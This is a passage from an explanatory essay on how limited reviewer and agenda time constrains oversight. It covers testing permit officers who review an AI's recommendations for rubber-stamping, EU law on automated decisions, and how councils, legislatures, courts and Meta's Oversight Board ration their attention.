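To see whether a reviewer can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, an office has to compare how often the reviewer refuses each kind. The careful reviewer refuses 90% of the harmful requests and about 5% of the harmless ones. The random reviewer refuses 7% of each.

### Tests for rubber-stamping

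The most direct test is to put cases with known faults in the queue, as Anthropic did. If the permit office added two a month, it would have 24 results after a year. If officers caught 18 of the 24 faulty cases, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 90%, so the office would not know precisely how good they were. But it could be sure that they were reading the cases, because officers who refused 7% of cases at random would catch five or more of the 24 only about 2% of the time.

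The test takes two of the 50 review places each month. At the earlier shadow price of 0.12 correct decisions per place, the office gives up about a quarter of a correct decision a month. The office also has to make sure that an approved test case never becomes a real permit. The faults in the test cases should resemble the AI's real mistakes, since an officer who spots a missing signature may still miss a drainage problem. Some test cases should be sound applications that the AI appears to recommend refusing, so that an officer can't pass by refusing everything.

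Planted cases don't suit a council. This one considers three items a month, so one fictitious permit would take a third of its agenda and mislead anyone following the meeting. The city could instead check whether councillors asked about the facts of a case, changed the permit's conditions or rejected the recommendation, though a council that receives only sound proposals would have little reason to do any of these.

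Review times are easier to collect, but they can identify only the worst cases. An officer who approves a 40-page file in 20 seconds has not read it, but one who takes an hour may have been doing something else. De Figueiredo and colleagues had to exclude 17 reviews that supposedly lasted more than 60 hours. Checking whether officers spend longer on complicated files than on simple ones is more informative. A minimum time per case would mostly lead officers to leave files open. Huang quotes a related warning from Judge Richard Posner that keeping lists of overdue opinions may make judges write faster but worse.

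Asking for reasons can show whether a reviewer understood the case. If only refusals need a reason, as in Utah, approving takes less work, so an office should ask for a reason for approvals too. Written reasons can also become standard phrases, especially if the officer can copy them from the AI's summary. A manager could therefore pick a few approved files each month and ask the officer what the main objection was and what would have led to a refusal. An officer may forget the details of a sound decision, so the manager should ask within a day or two of the approval.

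An office can also give officers a few cases without showing them the AI's recommendation. If they often disagree with the AI on these cases but almost never when they can see its recommendation, they are probably just following it. Following it may lead to better decisions, so the office still needs to find out whether the officers or the AI were right when they disagreed.

### What European law requires

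Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

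Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if a person merely signs off on it. Human oversight must be meaningful, and the person responsible must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

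The bank held what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but the court looked at real authority. If a city's officers nearly always follow the AI's recommendation, the city could face the same argument that the recommendation is the decision. The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it doesn't settle how courts will treat a recommendation produced and used within the same office.

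Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, at least two people must separately confirm a match.

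These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Ordinary building permits are not on the list, so the imaginary city's system might never fall under Article 14.

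Neither law sets a maximum caseload. If a proper review takes an hour and officers have time for 50 a month, requiring them to approve all 1,000 monthly applications would leave three minutes for each. The officers could have all the training and authority the AI Act requires and still not have time to use them.

### Can a weak check be worse than none?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies can do harm. Green surveyed 41 of them and found that they generally assume people can perform oversight that, on the available evidence, they cannot. The policies therefore give false reassurance. A government can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm because a person makes the final decision, and that person takes the blame when something goes wrong. Without such a policy, officials might have to ask whether to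 use the algorithm at all.

One reply is that even a weak check catches some errors. Utah's judges refused about 6% of first applications, and if some of those applications were unlawful, residents were better off than with no judge. Green's objection still holds if the check also makes people less careful elsewhere. Suppose a city would reject an AI that makes 100 errors a month, but accepts it because officers sign every decision. If hurried officers catch ten of the errors, 90 remain, and the city has more errors than before if its old procedure made fewer than 90.

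Defenders of the legal standards can also point out that the standards require meaningful human involvement, so rubber-stamping breaches them. The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to pass off an automated decision as a human one. But an applicant who wants to rely on this needs evidence of how the officers worked, which an approval rate doesn't provide. Unless offices have to run tests and disclose the results, most applicants will have no way to know whether an officer reviewed their case carefully or just signed off on it.

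Human involvement has purposes besides catching errors. An officer can listen to an applicant who says the plans were misread, and can be held responsible for the answer. Neither requires an officer to sign every file. The city could openly let the AI decide routine cases and reserve officers' time for applicants who object, though people who don't know how to object would gain little.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit both to public review before using it. A trial with planted faults could supply some of that evidence, but only if officers have as many cases to read during the trial as they will afterwards.

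## How many decisions a legislature or council can take

A council's agenda capacity is the number of matters it can discuss and decide in a given period. It depends on how long the council's members spend on each item.

Suppose the imaginary city's council has 15 members and each speaks for 10 minutes on every item. An item then takes 150 minutes, so 200 hours of meetings a year allow 80 items. With n members who speak for k minutes each and H hours of meetings, the number of items is

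60H / (n · k)

| Members | 5 minutes each | 10 minutes each | 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 267 | 133 | 67 |
| 15 | 160 | 80 | 40 |
| 30 | 80 | 40 | 20 |

The council's 36 permit applications a year would leave 44 of the 80 items for the budget, the roads, the police and everything else. If the council had 30 members, the applications would leave four items for all other business.

### Who gets to speak

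The political theorist Bertrand de Jouvenel examined this problem in 1961 from the chair's point of view. His essay, published in French as *Le problème du Président de séance* (de Jouvenel, 2005), begins with 12 people sharing three hours equally, which gives each person 15 minutes. With 5,400 people, roughly the attendance at the largest assemblies in ancient Athens, each person gets two seconds.

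The chair therefore has to start from the shortest time in which someone can make a useful argument. If that is 15 minutes, a three-hour meeting has room for 12 speakers, however many people attend. Three-quarters of the members can't speak in an assembly of 48, and 449 out of every 450 can't in an assembly of 5,400. Giving all 5,400 their 15 minutes would take 150 days of nine hours each, and by the time of the vote members would barely remember the early speeches.

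A useful speech takes longer when the subject is complex or the audience knows little about it. A chair who wants to hear more people will tend to pick those who speak briefly. De Jouvenel imagines 16 speakers who need between 15 and 30 minutes each. Three hours is enough for six speeches of 30 minutes or eight of 22, but only the eight quickest speakers need 22 minutes or less. He warns that some people are brief because they leave out important facts. He concludes that an assembly is the wrong body to make a decision if it can't absorb the information the decision requires.

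In *On Democracy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) calculates that giving 10,000 citizens ten minutes each would take 208 eight-hour days. Electing representatives doesn't remove the limit. By Dahl's calculation, a member of the US House would need more than 20 years to give every adult in the district ten minutes. Dahl's "law of time and numbers" holds that the more citizens a democracy has, the less they can take part directly and the more they have to delegate.

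Most people don't want to speak on everything. Dahl cites records of 1,129 Vermont town meetings between 1970 and 1994. On average, peak attendance was 139, and 45 people spoke for about five minutes each. More people turn out when the business divides them than when it is trivial.

A council's capacity therefore depends on how much of its business is controversial. Suppose all 15 councillors speak on a quarter of the items and only three speak on the rest. The average item then takes 60 minutes, and the council can handle 200 a year. If half the items are controversial, the average rises to 90 minutes and the council can handle only 133. An AI that sends the council only the most disputed permits should expect the council to decide fewer of them than its past record suggests.

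### The plenary bottleneck

Legislatures run short of time even though most members stay silent in most debates. In *La organización de las legislaturas democráticas*, the political scientist Gary Cox (2008) traces this shortage to the rule that important bills pass only by a formal motion and a vote in the plenary, the meeting of all members, so every such bill needs some of the same limited time.

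Cox imagines a "legislative state of nature", an assembly without committees in which the majority decides, any member can propose a motion and nobody can cut off a speech. Once members want to pass more than a few bills, a bottleneck forms, and delaying a bill becomes much easier than passing one. Any member can hold up business by talking until the others meet his or her demands. In practice, a bill therefore needs almost everyone's consent, even though the formal rule is a majority vote.

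The shortage also makes deals hard to keep, because a member who votes for a colleague's bill can't be sure that the bill promised in return will reach a vote. Members like to impress their voters with speeches in plenary, which use up the whole assembly's time. If one member of the 15-member council spoke for ten hours more than the usual allowance over a year, the council would have time for four fewer items.

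Cox argues that all busy legislatures respond by limiting members' power to delay and by giving some members more control over the agenda than others. By "busy" he means that another day of sitting would take members away from valuable other work, such as campaigning. As with overtime for the officers, an extra council meeting is worth holding only if the items it adds are worth more than the work members give up to attend.

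A government that controls the parliamentary timetable can still be delayed. Döring's comparison of 18 countries in *Parliaments and Majority Rule in Western Europe* describes the British government of the 1980s as deciding Parliament's business on about 170 sitting days a year. The opposition could rarely defeat the government's bills, but it could upset the timetable by prolonging debates, so ministers had a reason to stay on good terms with it.

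### What legislatures and councils get through

In 2023, the first year of the 118th US Congress, members introduced 10,762 pieces of legislation, and 34 became law, according to *2023 congressional recap* (Howerter, 2024). The House sat for 657 hours and 43 minutes that year and the Senate for 841 hours and 11 minutes (Congressional Record, *Interim Résumé of Congressional Activity*, 2024). If the House had divided its time equally among all 10,762 pieces of legislation, each would have had three minutes and 40 seconds.

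The number of laws a legislature passes in a year is a poor measure of how many it could pass. A table in the Congressional Record (2026), apparently for 2024, lists 237 new public laws, seven times as many as in 2023, although both chambers sat for fewer hours. This is partly because bills stay alive for both years of a Congress, so members could finish in 2024 what they had begun in 2023. The House also spent some of 2023 choosing two Speakers, the first after 15 ballots.

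The two years together would give about 271 laws. That is at most 2.5% of the bills, and counting any introduced in 2024 would lower the share. But members introduce many of the other bills to make a point or please supporters, and more debating time would not have created a majority for them, so they aren't a backlog like the permit office's.

The British House of Commons sat for 1,556 hours and 30 minutes over 213 days in its 2022–23 session, according to UK Parliament. If each of its 650 members spoke for ten minutes on every bill, one bill would take 108 hours, and 14 bills would take up almost the whole session.

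Councils are closer to the permit example. In *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, Martin and Venugopal (2026) transcribed more than 25,000 meetings held by 115 California cities between 2015 and 2024.

| Council meetings in California | Average |
|---|---|
| Meetings per city per year | 25.6 |
| Length of a meeting | 3.0 hours |
| Speakers per meeting | 34.2 |
| Members of the public among them | 17.4 |
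| Issues per meeting | 13.5 |
| Share of issues with a vote | 43% |
| Share of votes that were unanimous | 86% |
| Share of votes that failed | 1% |

These averages imply about 77 hours of meetings a year, with 346 issues and 149 votes, or about 13 minutes per issue on average. The counts are approximate because a language model divided the transcripts into issues, including some that residents raised outside the published agenda. The researchers checked the model's output by hand for seven meetings.

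At 150 minutes an item, a council with 77 hours a year could take only 31 items. The California councils take far more because most items pass with little or no debate. They pass some in batches with a single vote, but when each batch is counted as one vote, the share of votes that are unanimous falls only to 85.5%. In the modern US Congress, about 10% of recorded votes have nobody against.

Such agreement could be a sign of rubber-stamping. It could also mean that city staff settle disputes before the meeting, or hold back proposals that would lose.

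Land use and zoning made up 9.3% of the issues, and councils voted on 55% of those, or about 18 a year for an average city. The imaginary council's 36 permits are twice that. Land-use items also had the largest share of close votes and drew more residents to speak, so a disputed permit is likely to need more than the average 13 minutes.

The residents who use this time are unrepresentative of the city. About one registered voter in 1,000 spoke at a council meeting in a given year. Those who did were on average four years older than other registered voters, and 62% were white and non-Hispanic, compared with 46% of the others. *Meetings with costly participation* (Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner, 2000) shows in a model that when taking part is a burden, few people do so and they hold extreme positions. The California data don't establish whether the speakers' views are more extreme.

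### How issues crowd each other out

When the agenda is full, a new issue can get time only if others lose it. In 1988, the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk described places of public debate as having a fixed "carrying capacity". Castaldo, Venturini and colleagues (2020), in *Junk News Bubbles*, turned this idea into a mathematical model of online media. In each round, every issue i has a potential visibility p_i, and its actual share of attention is

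π_i = p_i / Σ p_j

where the sum covers all issues, so the shares always add up to one.

Suppose a council spends 100 hours a year on three issues: 50 on housing, 30 on roads and 20 on parks. Then a flood demands 25 more hours. If the council can't sit longer and cuts everything by the same proportion, housing gets 40 hours, roads 24, parks 16 and the flood 20. Parks lose a fifth of their time although nothing about them has changed.

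In practice the cuts may be much less even. The model also makes issues more visible if they gained attention in the previous round and less visible if they lost it, so an issue can keep losing attention after the event that displaced it. Castaldo and colleagues call this a toy model and did not fit it to data, so it shows how crowding-out can work but does not measure how much of it occurs in a legislature.

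In Döring's comparison, individual members of the Swiss parliament proposed 426 motions between the winter of 1987 and the summer of 1990, and only 35 reached the agenda. Döring attributes this partly to the chamber's deference to the government, so lack of time was probably not the only reason.

Competition for places on the agenda can also change the proposals. *Auctioning off the Agenda* (Čopič and Katz, 2007) models two committees that each want a change on a different matter. A Speaker who dislikes both changes has to schedule exactly one and picks the smaller. In one version, each committee would rather have a slightly smaller change on its own matter than let the other's go through, so each keeps proposing a smaller change than the other until the only possible outcome is no change. If the agenda has room for both proposals, both changes can pass.

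### Long neglect and sudden change

The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue that limited attention makes policy change in bursts. A legislature can work on only a few problems at a time, so it leaves most policies almost untouched for years, and they can become less and less suited to current conditions. When a problem finally reaches the agenda, the legislature makes a large correction.

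Suppose a city's flood rules fall behind the actual risk by 2 points a year, and its busy council takes up a problem only when the gap reaches 20 points. The rules stay the same for ten years and then change by 20 points at once. If the council had more time and could act at a gap of 6 points, it would change the rules by 6 points every three years. The risk grows at the same rate in both cases, but the busier council, whose 20-point threshold works like a high λ, makes larger and rarer changes.

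To test their argument, Jones and Baumgartner sorted US federal spending since the Second World War into consistent categories. They calculated each category's yearly percentage change and plotted all the changes. If budgets adjusted smoothly to many small, unrelated pressures, the plot should resemble a bell curve. It had far more tiny changes than a bell curve would, more very large ones, and fewer moderate ones.

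Statisticians measure this shape with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A budget that stays flat for 18 years, rises by 20% in one year and falls by 20% in another has a kurtosis of 10. One that alternates between 5% rises and 5% cuts has a kurtosis of 1.

High kurtosis doesn't prove that a crowded agenda caused the bursts. Wars and recessions arrive suddenly, and a government that responded to them at once would also have a few very large changes in its budget. Combining different categories can produce the same pattern. If yearly changes have a standard deviation of 1 point in half the categories and 5 points in the other half, and the changes in each category follow a bell curve, the combined data have a kurtosis of about 5.6.

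Jones, Baumgartner and their colleagues partly answered the first objection by comparing institutions. Budgets, which need agreement from many people, generally had higher kurtosis than election results or congressional hearings. This suggests that lawmaking procedures make policy change more sudden than outside events alone would. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of limited agenda time from that of other obstacles, such as vetoes.

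### Committees, staff and omnibus bills

One objection to this arithmetic is that legislatures don't do all their work in the plenary. Suppose the 15-member council splits into three committees of five, which meet at the same time and make final decisions. If each member speaks for 10 minutes, an item takes 50 minutes, so each committee can decide 240 items in 200 hours. Together they decide 720, nine times as many as the full council, because each item has a third as many speakers and three debates run at once.

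If the full council has to spend ten minutes confirming each decision, members can complete 450 items in their 200 hours, spending 125 hours in committee and 75 in the full council. Ten councillors spend only those ten minutes on any given item, so much of the real authority passes to the five who studied it in committee.

Some legislatures delegate final decisions. In Italy, committees can pass minor laws, known as *leggine*, without a plenary vote, and other parliaments let the executive issue decrees. Cox considers this only a partial solution, because the plenary can always take back a delegated decision. Opponents can reopen the matter if they can get it onto the plenary agenda.

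Staff can save time by settling technical questions and drafting compromises, so that members need to discuss only what remains in dispute. They don't shorten a debate when members understand the facts but still disagree. It is hard to estimate how much staff add to capacity, and Cox knew of no survey comparing the staff of the world's legislatures.

Counts of laws understate how many matters a legislature decides, because omnibus bills combine many measures in one. Howerter's figure of 34 laws for 2023, for example, leaves out bills that Congress passed as parts of other legislation. But combining measures doesn't give members more time to consider each one. If the city council put 20 permits into a single 150-minute item, it could decide 1,600 permits a year, with seven and a half minutes of debate on each. A councillor who objected to one permit would have to accept it or vote against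 the other 19 as well.

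## How courts, legislatures and councils limit what reaches them

Committees and omnibus bills help a legislature get through more business. A court or council can also reduce the business that needs all its members. It can choose to hear only a few cases, let measures pass unless someone objects, wait for complaints, make a general rule, or divide its members into panels that decide for everyone. These methods all save time by deciding some matters without a full debate, but they miss different kinds of error.

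### Choosing a few cases from many

The US Supreme Court has chosen most of its own cases since Congress gave it that power in 1925. Someone who loses in a lower court can file a petition for a hearing. For most of the justices, a shared pool of law clerks reads the petitions and summarises each one in a memo. The Chief Justice then circulates a list of petitions worth discussing. Any justice can add to the list, and the Court turns down the other petitions without discussion. A petition needs the votes of four of the nine justices to be granted a hearing, a practice known as the rule of four.

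The rule of four lets a minority of justices get a case heard even though they may lose it, since winning takes five votes. The number of votes required to hear a case also affects how many cases the court hears, and a change of one vote can make a large difference. Suppose each justice independently voted to hear a random 30% of petitions. About 96% of petitions would get at least one vote, 27% would get at least four, and 10% would get at least five. These figures are only illustrative, because real justices are much choosier and agree more often than chance.

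The U.S. Supreme Court received 3,856 cases in the term that began in October 2024 and heard argument in 73, according to its *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025). That is about one for every 53 filings, although some of the 73 had arrived in an earlier term. Under the Court's Rule 10, the justices look mainly for important questions of federal law, especially ones that lower courts have answered differently. They rarely take a case just because a lower court misapplied a settled rule, so someone who loses because of such a mistake probably won't get it corrected. A refusal to hear a case doesn't mean the justices think the judgment was right.

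The cases the US Supreme Court takes don't show how often lower courts go wrong, since the justices pick cases partly because they suspect a mistake. In the 2024–25 term they reversed all four cases they decided from the Ninth Circuit and ten of 13 from the Fifth, according to SCOTUSblog's *Stat Pack for the 2024-25 Term* (2025). The justices decide only a small fraction of appeals, as the regional appeal courts received 41,824 cases in the year to September 2025.

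A justice may vote against hearing a case even when she thinks the lower court got it wrong. If she expects to lose, a refusal keeps the error in one part of the country instead of making it a national precedent. H. W. Perry described these "defensive denials" in *Deciding to Decide* (1991), a study based on interviews with justices and their clerks.

Parties in a hurry can bypass the selection process by applying for an emergency order, on which the justices usually rule without hearing argument. The justices made 108 such decisions in the 2024 term, nearly twice the number of signed opinions (56), according to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation. By 25 September 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Opinions of the Court* listed 73 opinions for the 2025 term, and the latest two also dealt with such applications. A limit on full hearings can therefore push urgent and important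 questions into a quicker procedure with less debate.

The Oversight Board is far more selective. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set it up as an independent body to review the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Users can appeal to it, and Meta can refer cases. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than in 2023, and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals.

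The Oversight Board's *Overarching Criteria for Case Selection* (2024) favour cases that could set important precedents, matter to public debate and affect many people. They also call for a range of regions and languages. Seven priorities, including elections, armed conflict, hate speech and automated enforcement, narrow the choice further. An undated Oversight Board presentation adds practical questions, such as whether people strongly disagree about the post and whether Meta's rules are clear. In *What We're Working on Next*, Carozza (2026), a co-chair of the Board, announced more work on AI and on young people. Under any of these criteria, a routine error, such as the wrongful removal of a plumber's advertisement, has almost no chance of being selected.

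Selection by the Oversight Board can be enough to get a mistake corrected. Of the 65 decisions, 31 were summary decisions, which the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* defines as cases where Meta changes its mind after the Board selects them. Meta evidently could recognise these mistakes once it looked again. It presumably made others among the half-million appeals the Board did not select, but the selected cases can't be used to estimate how many, because the Board looks for doubtful ones. If just 10% of the appeals were justified, Meta made about 55,800 wrong decisions, and 65 rulings could directly correct little more than 0.1% of them.

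### Passing a measure unless someone objects

The British Parliament uses tacit approval for most statutory instruments, the detailed regulations that ministers make under powers in an Act. Under the negative procedure, a minister usually signs an instrument into law and then lays it before Parliament. It stays in force unless the Commons or the Lords votes to annul it, normally within 40 days. An MP who objects submits a motion known as a prayer. According to UK Parliament's *Negative procedure*, MPs will probably debate a prayer from the official Opposition, but probably not one from a backbencher.

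In *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*, Fox and Fowler (2021) counted what happened to these instruments in the Commons in the 2019–21 session.

| Instruments that ministers signed before laying them | Number |
|---|---|
| Laid before Parliament | over 800 |
| MPs submitted a prayer against them | 13 |
| MPs debated them | 8 |
| MPs debated them within the 40 days | 3 |
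| MPs annulled them | 0 |

An objection usually leads to a debate only if the government, which controls the timetable, allows one. Even the Leader of the Opposition, who objected to 11 of the instruments, got debates on only seven. A debate after the deadline has much less force, because the law no longer clearly obliges the government to withdraw an instrument that MPs reject.

MPs have annulled only six negative instruments since the current law took effect, four of them in 1951 and the last in 1979. The Lords last annulled one, the rules for elections to the new Greater London Authority, on 22 February 2000, according to the Institute for Government and Hansard (2002), Parliament's official record. In the three sessions from 1997 to 2000, ministers laid 4,098 negative instruments before the Commons, and MPs voted on 18 of them, or 0.4%, according to figures in Hansard.

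Other kinds of statutory instrument rarely fail either. Mitchell, in *The dangers of delegated legislation*, reports a count by Lord Judge, a former head of the judiciary, who found that either House had rejected 17 of the 170,000 instruments made since 1950, or one in 10,000. In February 2026 the Lords defeated a motion to stop regulations about interference with key infrastructure by 295 votes to 62 (Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2026)).

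A low rejection rate isn't enough to show rubber-stamping, just as a reviewer's high approval rate isn't. The prayers that never reached a debate are better evidence of a problem, because someone had noticed an instrument and objected in the proper way. Objections continue, with 112 entries in TheyWorkForYou's *Decisions tagged 'Objection to Statutory Instrument'*, the latest from 9 March 2026. As a partial remedy, a parliamentary committee can recommend the affirmative procedure, under which Parliament has to approve the instrument. UK Parliament's *The Legislative Process* notes that the government can refuse but has to explain why.

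An objection takes effect more immediately in the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states meet. National ambassadors and their staff negotiate most measures beforehand. If they agree on one, it goes on the ministers' agenda as an "A" item, which ministers adopt without discussion. Matters that still need debate are "B" items. Under the Council's rules of procedure, an "A" item comes off the agenda if any minister or the European Commission asks, unless the Council decides otherwise.

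Many city councils have a similar device, the consent agenda. Staff list the routine items, and the council passes the whole list in one vote. A councillor who objects to one item, such as one permit in a batch of 20, can usually ask to take it off the list and debate it separately. No regular count like the British one seems to exist for "A" items or consent agendas, so it is hard to tell how often an objection changes the result.

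Giving every member this power also makes obstruction easier. In the imaginary city's 15-member council, where a full debate takes 150 minutes, a councillor who took 16 items off the list in a year would use 40 hours, a fifth of the council's meeting time.

Tacit approval also relies on someone reading the list. Suppose it has 60 items and each of the 15 councillors has time to read four. If they pick their four at random, each item has about a 36% chance of going unread, so around 21 items pass without anyone reading them. The councillors could cover all 60 in the same time by dividing the list among themselves. If they don't, they will probably miss more than 21, because most of them will read the same few conspicuous items and assume that a colleague has checked the rest.

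### Waiting for complaints

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In a "police patrol", members examine a sample of an agency's decisions on their own initiative. With "fire alarms", they give citizens and interest groups ways to challenge decisions, and step in when someone complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members sensibly preferred alarms, because patrols use up time on decisions that bother nobody and can still miss ones that do. People who complain also do much of the work of finding the problem. McCubbins and Schwartz therefore rejected the view of many observers that the shortage of patrols showed Congress was neglecting its job.

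An example with invented figures shows how much time alarms can save. Suppose the city's AI decides 500 permits affecting homeowners and 500 affecting tenants, and gets 25 wrong in each group. Homeowners complain about 80% of the wrong decisions that affect them and tenants about 8%, and both groups complain about 2% of the correct ones.

| | Homeowners | Tenants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 25 | 25 | 50 |
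| Complaints about wrong decisions | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Complaints about correct decisions | 9.5 | 9.5 | 19 |

Officers find 22 errors if they look into all 41 complaints, but about two if they check 41 decisions at random. Looking into complaints is better even for the tenants, because it uncovers two of the errors affecting them instead of about one.

But the complaints give a false picture of where the AI goes wrong. Homeowners' complaints reveal ten times as many errors as tenants' complaints, although both groups suffer the same number. If the city used complaints to decide where to improve the AI, it would work on homeowners' permits and neglect tenants'. Checking 200 random decisions from each group would turn up about ten errors in each, enough to correct this impression. Patrols like this find errors slowly, but they give a good estimate of how common errors are among people who don't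 complain.

Complaints can be very informative when people make them. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between social media platforms and users in the EU, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. In the cases where it could see the post, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. This is weak evidence about the platforms' decisions in general, because people mostly contest the ones they think are wrong. The Centre also received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. When a complaint system works well and becomes better known, it can receive more complaints than its staff can handle.

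Many people who have a right to complain don't use it. According to Meta, users could have appealed more than 200,000 decisions from its internal escalation process to the Oversight Board in August 2024. They appealed just over 220, about one in 900. Nearly all of these decisions came with the reference number that a user needs to appeal, so missing numbers can't explain the low rate. Most users may have accepted the decision, and others may not have known about the Board or thought an appeal worth the trouble.

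The regional split of appeals also suggests that some people find it easier to appeal than others. The Oversight Board received 33% of its 2024 appeals from the United States and Canada, 7% from Central and South Asia and 3% from Sub-Saharan Africa. These shares don't just reflect the number of users, since India alone has more Facebook users than the United States and Canada together. Differences in language, trust or how Meta moderates posts could all contribute. The Board aims to choose cases from many regions, but it can do so only if someone in those regions appeals or Meta refers a case.

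Making complaints easier is one remedy. In October 2025 the European Commission found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain why they disputed a decision or provide evidence. Reporting illegal content could take up to 20 clicks. According to the Lithuanian news report *„Facebook“ ir „Instagram“ supaprastins pranešimų ir skundų teikimą ES* (tv3.lt), Meta has since made binding commitments to simplify reporting and accept explanations with up to three attachments, and has four months to carry them out.

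Better forms won't help people who never learn that a decision affected them, such as a family that would have rented a flat if the city had allowed the owner to build it. Young children and people who fear retaliation also need someone else to complain for them. McCubbins and Schwartz noted that Congress can pay for such help, citing the Legal Services Corporation, which funds lawyers for people who can't afford them. Such programmes reach only people with a problem that they or a lawyer can recognise, so some patrols are still necessary.

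### Settling a whole class of cases at once

A council that keeps receiving similar cases can save time by deciding in advance how to treat all of them. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers have already decided which speeds are too fast. A ban on driving at an "excessive" speed is a standard, because a court has to decide afterwards what counted as excessive. A rule usually takes more effort to write, but saves effort each time someone applies or obeys it, so the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) concludes in *Rules versus Standards* that rules tend to be better for situations that come up often, and standards for rare ones.

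Let R be the extra time needed to write a rule, s the time each case takes without it and r the time each case takes with it. The rule saves time once the number of cases N is large enough that

N · (s − r) > R

Suppose the council spends 150 minutes on every nightclub application and would need 900 minutes to agree on a rule about noise, closing times and distance from homes. Officers or the AI could then apply the rule, but one application in ten would fit it so badly that the council would still hold a full debate. The council's average time per application would fall to 15 minutes, and by the seventh application it would have saved more time than it spent agreeing on the rule. That would take seven months if the city gets 12 applications a year. If it gets one every two years, it would take about 14 years, and the rule may be out of date by then.

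A rule also lets people know in advance what is allowed. Someone who can read that the city allows no nightclubs within 100 metres of a school won't rent a building next to one. But a rule can forbid harmless cases and allow harmful ones. A quiet jazz club with thick walls may fail the distance test while a noisy bar passes it. Kaplow warns against exaggerating this objection, since it often compares a crude rule with a standard applied ideally. Rules can be detailed, and a hurried official may apply a vague standard crudely.

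A court can achieve some of the same saving by choosing cases for their value as precedent. When the Supreme Court settles a question on which lower courts disagree, it also settles many cases it will never hear. The Oversight Board attempts something similar by adding recommendations about general policy to its rulings on individual posts. The rulings bind Meta, which must also answer the recommendations within 60 days but can decline them. The Board also gives opinions on policies without ruling on a particular post.

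One such recommendation came from a 2022 case about a post that showed the sexual assault of a woman in India. The Board asked Meta to allow some posts of this kind if they aim to raise awareness of abuse. Over three months from December 2024, the company identified more than 15,000 posts that met the new criteria, some of which it would previously have removed. After another case, about an altered video of President Biden, Meta began labelling AI-generated content. Over 29 days in October 2024, Facebook users saw more than 360 million items with these labels. A single case can therefore affect many posts, though these figures don't measure whether Meta applied the new policies correctly.

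The Board depends on Meta to carry out its recommendations. By its own count, the company had implemented, was working on or said it was already doing 74% of the 317 recommendations made since 2021. Published information confirmed full or partial implementation of 107, or about a third. Turner (2026) writes for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, though a response can be a refusal.

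Making a rule from one case is also risky if that case is unusual. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer (2006), in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, argues that the details of the dispute at hand can mislead judges about the many other cases their rule will cover. If the council's first nightclub application came from an owner with a criminal record, councillors might write a stricter rule than they would want for everyone else. They could reduce this risk by collecting several typical applications before writing the rule, but they would then have to decide those cases one by one or make the applicants wait.

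### Dividing the work among panels

A court with many judges can hear several cases at once by letting small panels decide for the whole court. US federal appeal courts normally use panels of three. The Oversight Board had received more than 20,000 cases when it assigned its first six, each to a panel of five members (Oversight Board, 2020). Dividing the imaginary council's 15 members into three committees of five raised the number of items it could decide in a year from 80 to 720.

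The result may then depend on who is on the panel. Suppose eight of the 15 councillors favour a permit and seven oppose it. The full council would approve it, but a committee of five drawn at random would refuse it 43% of the time. Two committees drawn separately for identical permits would disagree almost half the time. The problem is much smaller when opinion is less divided. If 12 councillors favour a permit and three oppose it, a random committee would refuse it only about 2% of the time.

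Choosing committee members for their expertise can improve decisions on technical matters, but it may also make a committee less representative of the council. For example, farmers may volunteer for the committee that handles farm buildings, and the committee that handles nightclubs may have no members who like loud music.

US appeal courts generally require later panels to follow earlier ones in the same circuit. This makes results more consistent and predictable, but it gives great weight to the first panel. Under this rule, the minority's view in the council divided eight to seven would have a 43% chance of governing all later permits of the same kind. Courts can correct this by rehearing a case before all or most of their judges, which normally requires a majority vote of the active judges. The Oversight Board's members can similarly vote to send a case to a new panel.

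Rehearings quickly use up the time that panels save. If the council's committees decided every item and the full council then debated one in ten again for 150 minutes each, the council could complete about 379 items a year instead of 720. It should therefore reserve full debates for close votes and conflicts between committees, because a randomly chosen committee seldom goes against a large majority.

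### Sharing out the remaining time

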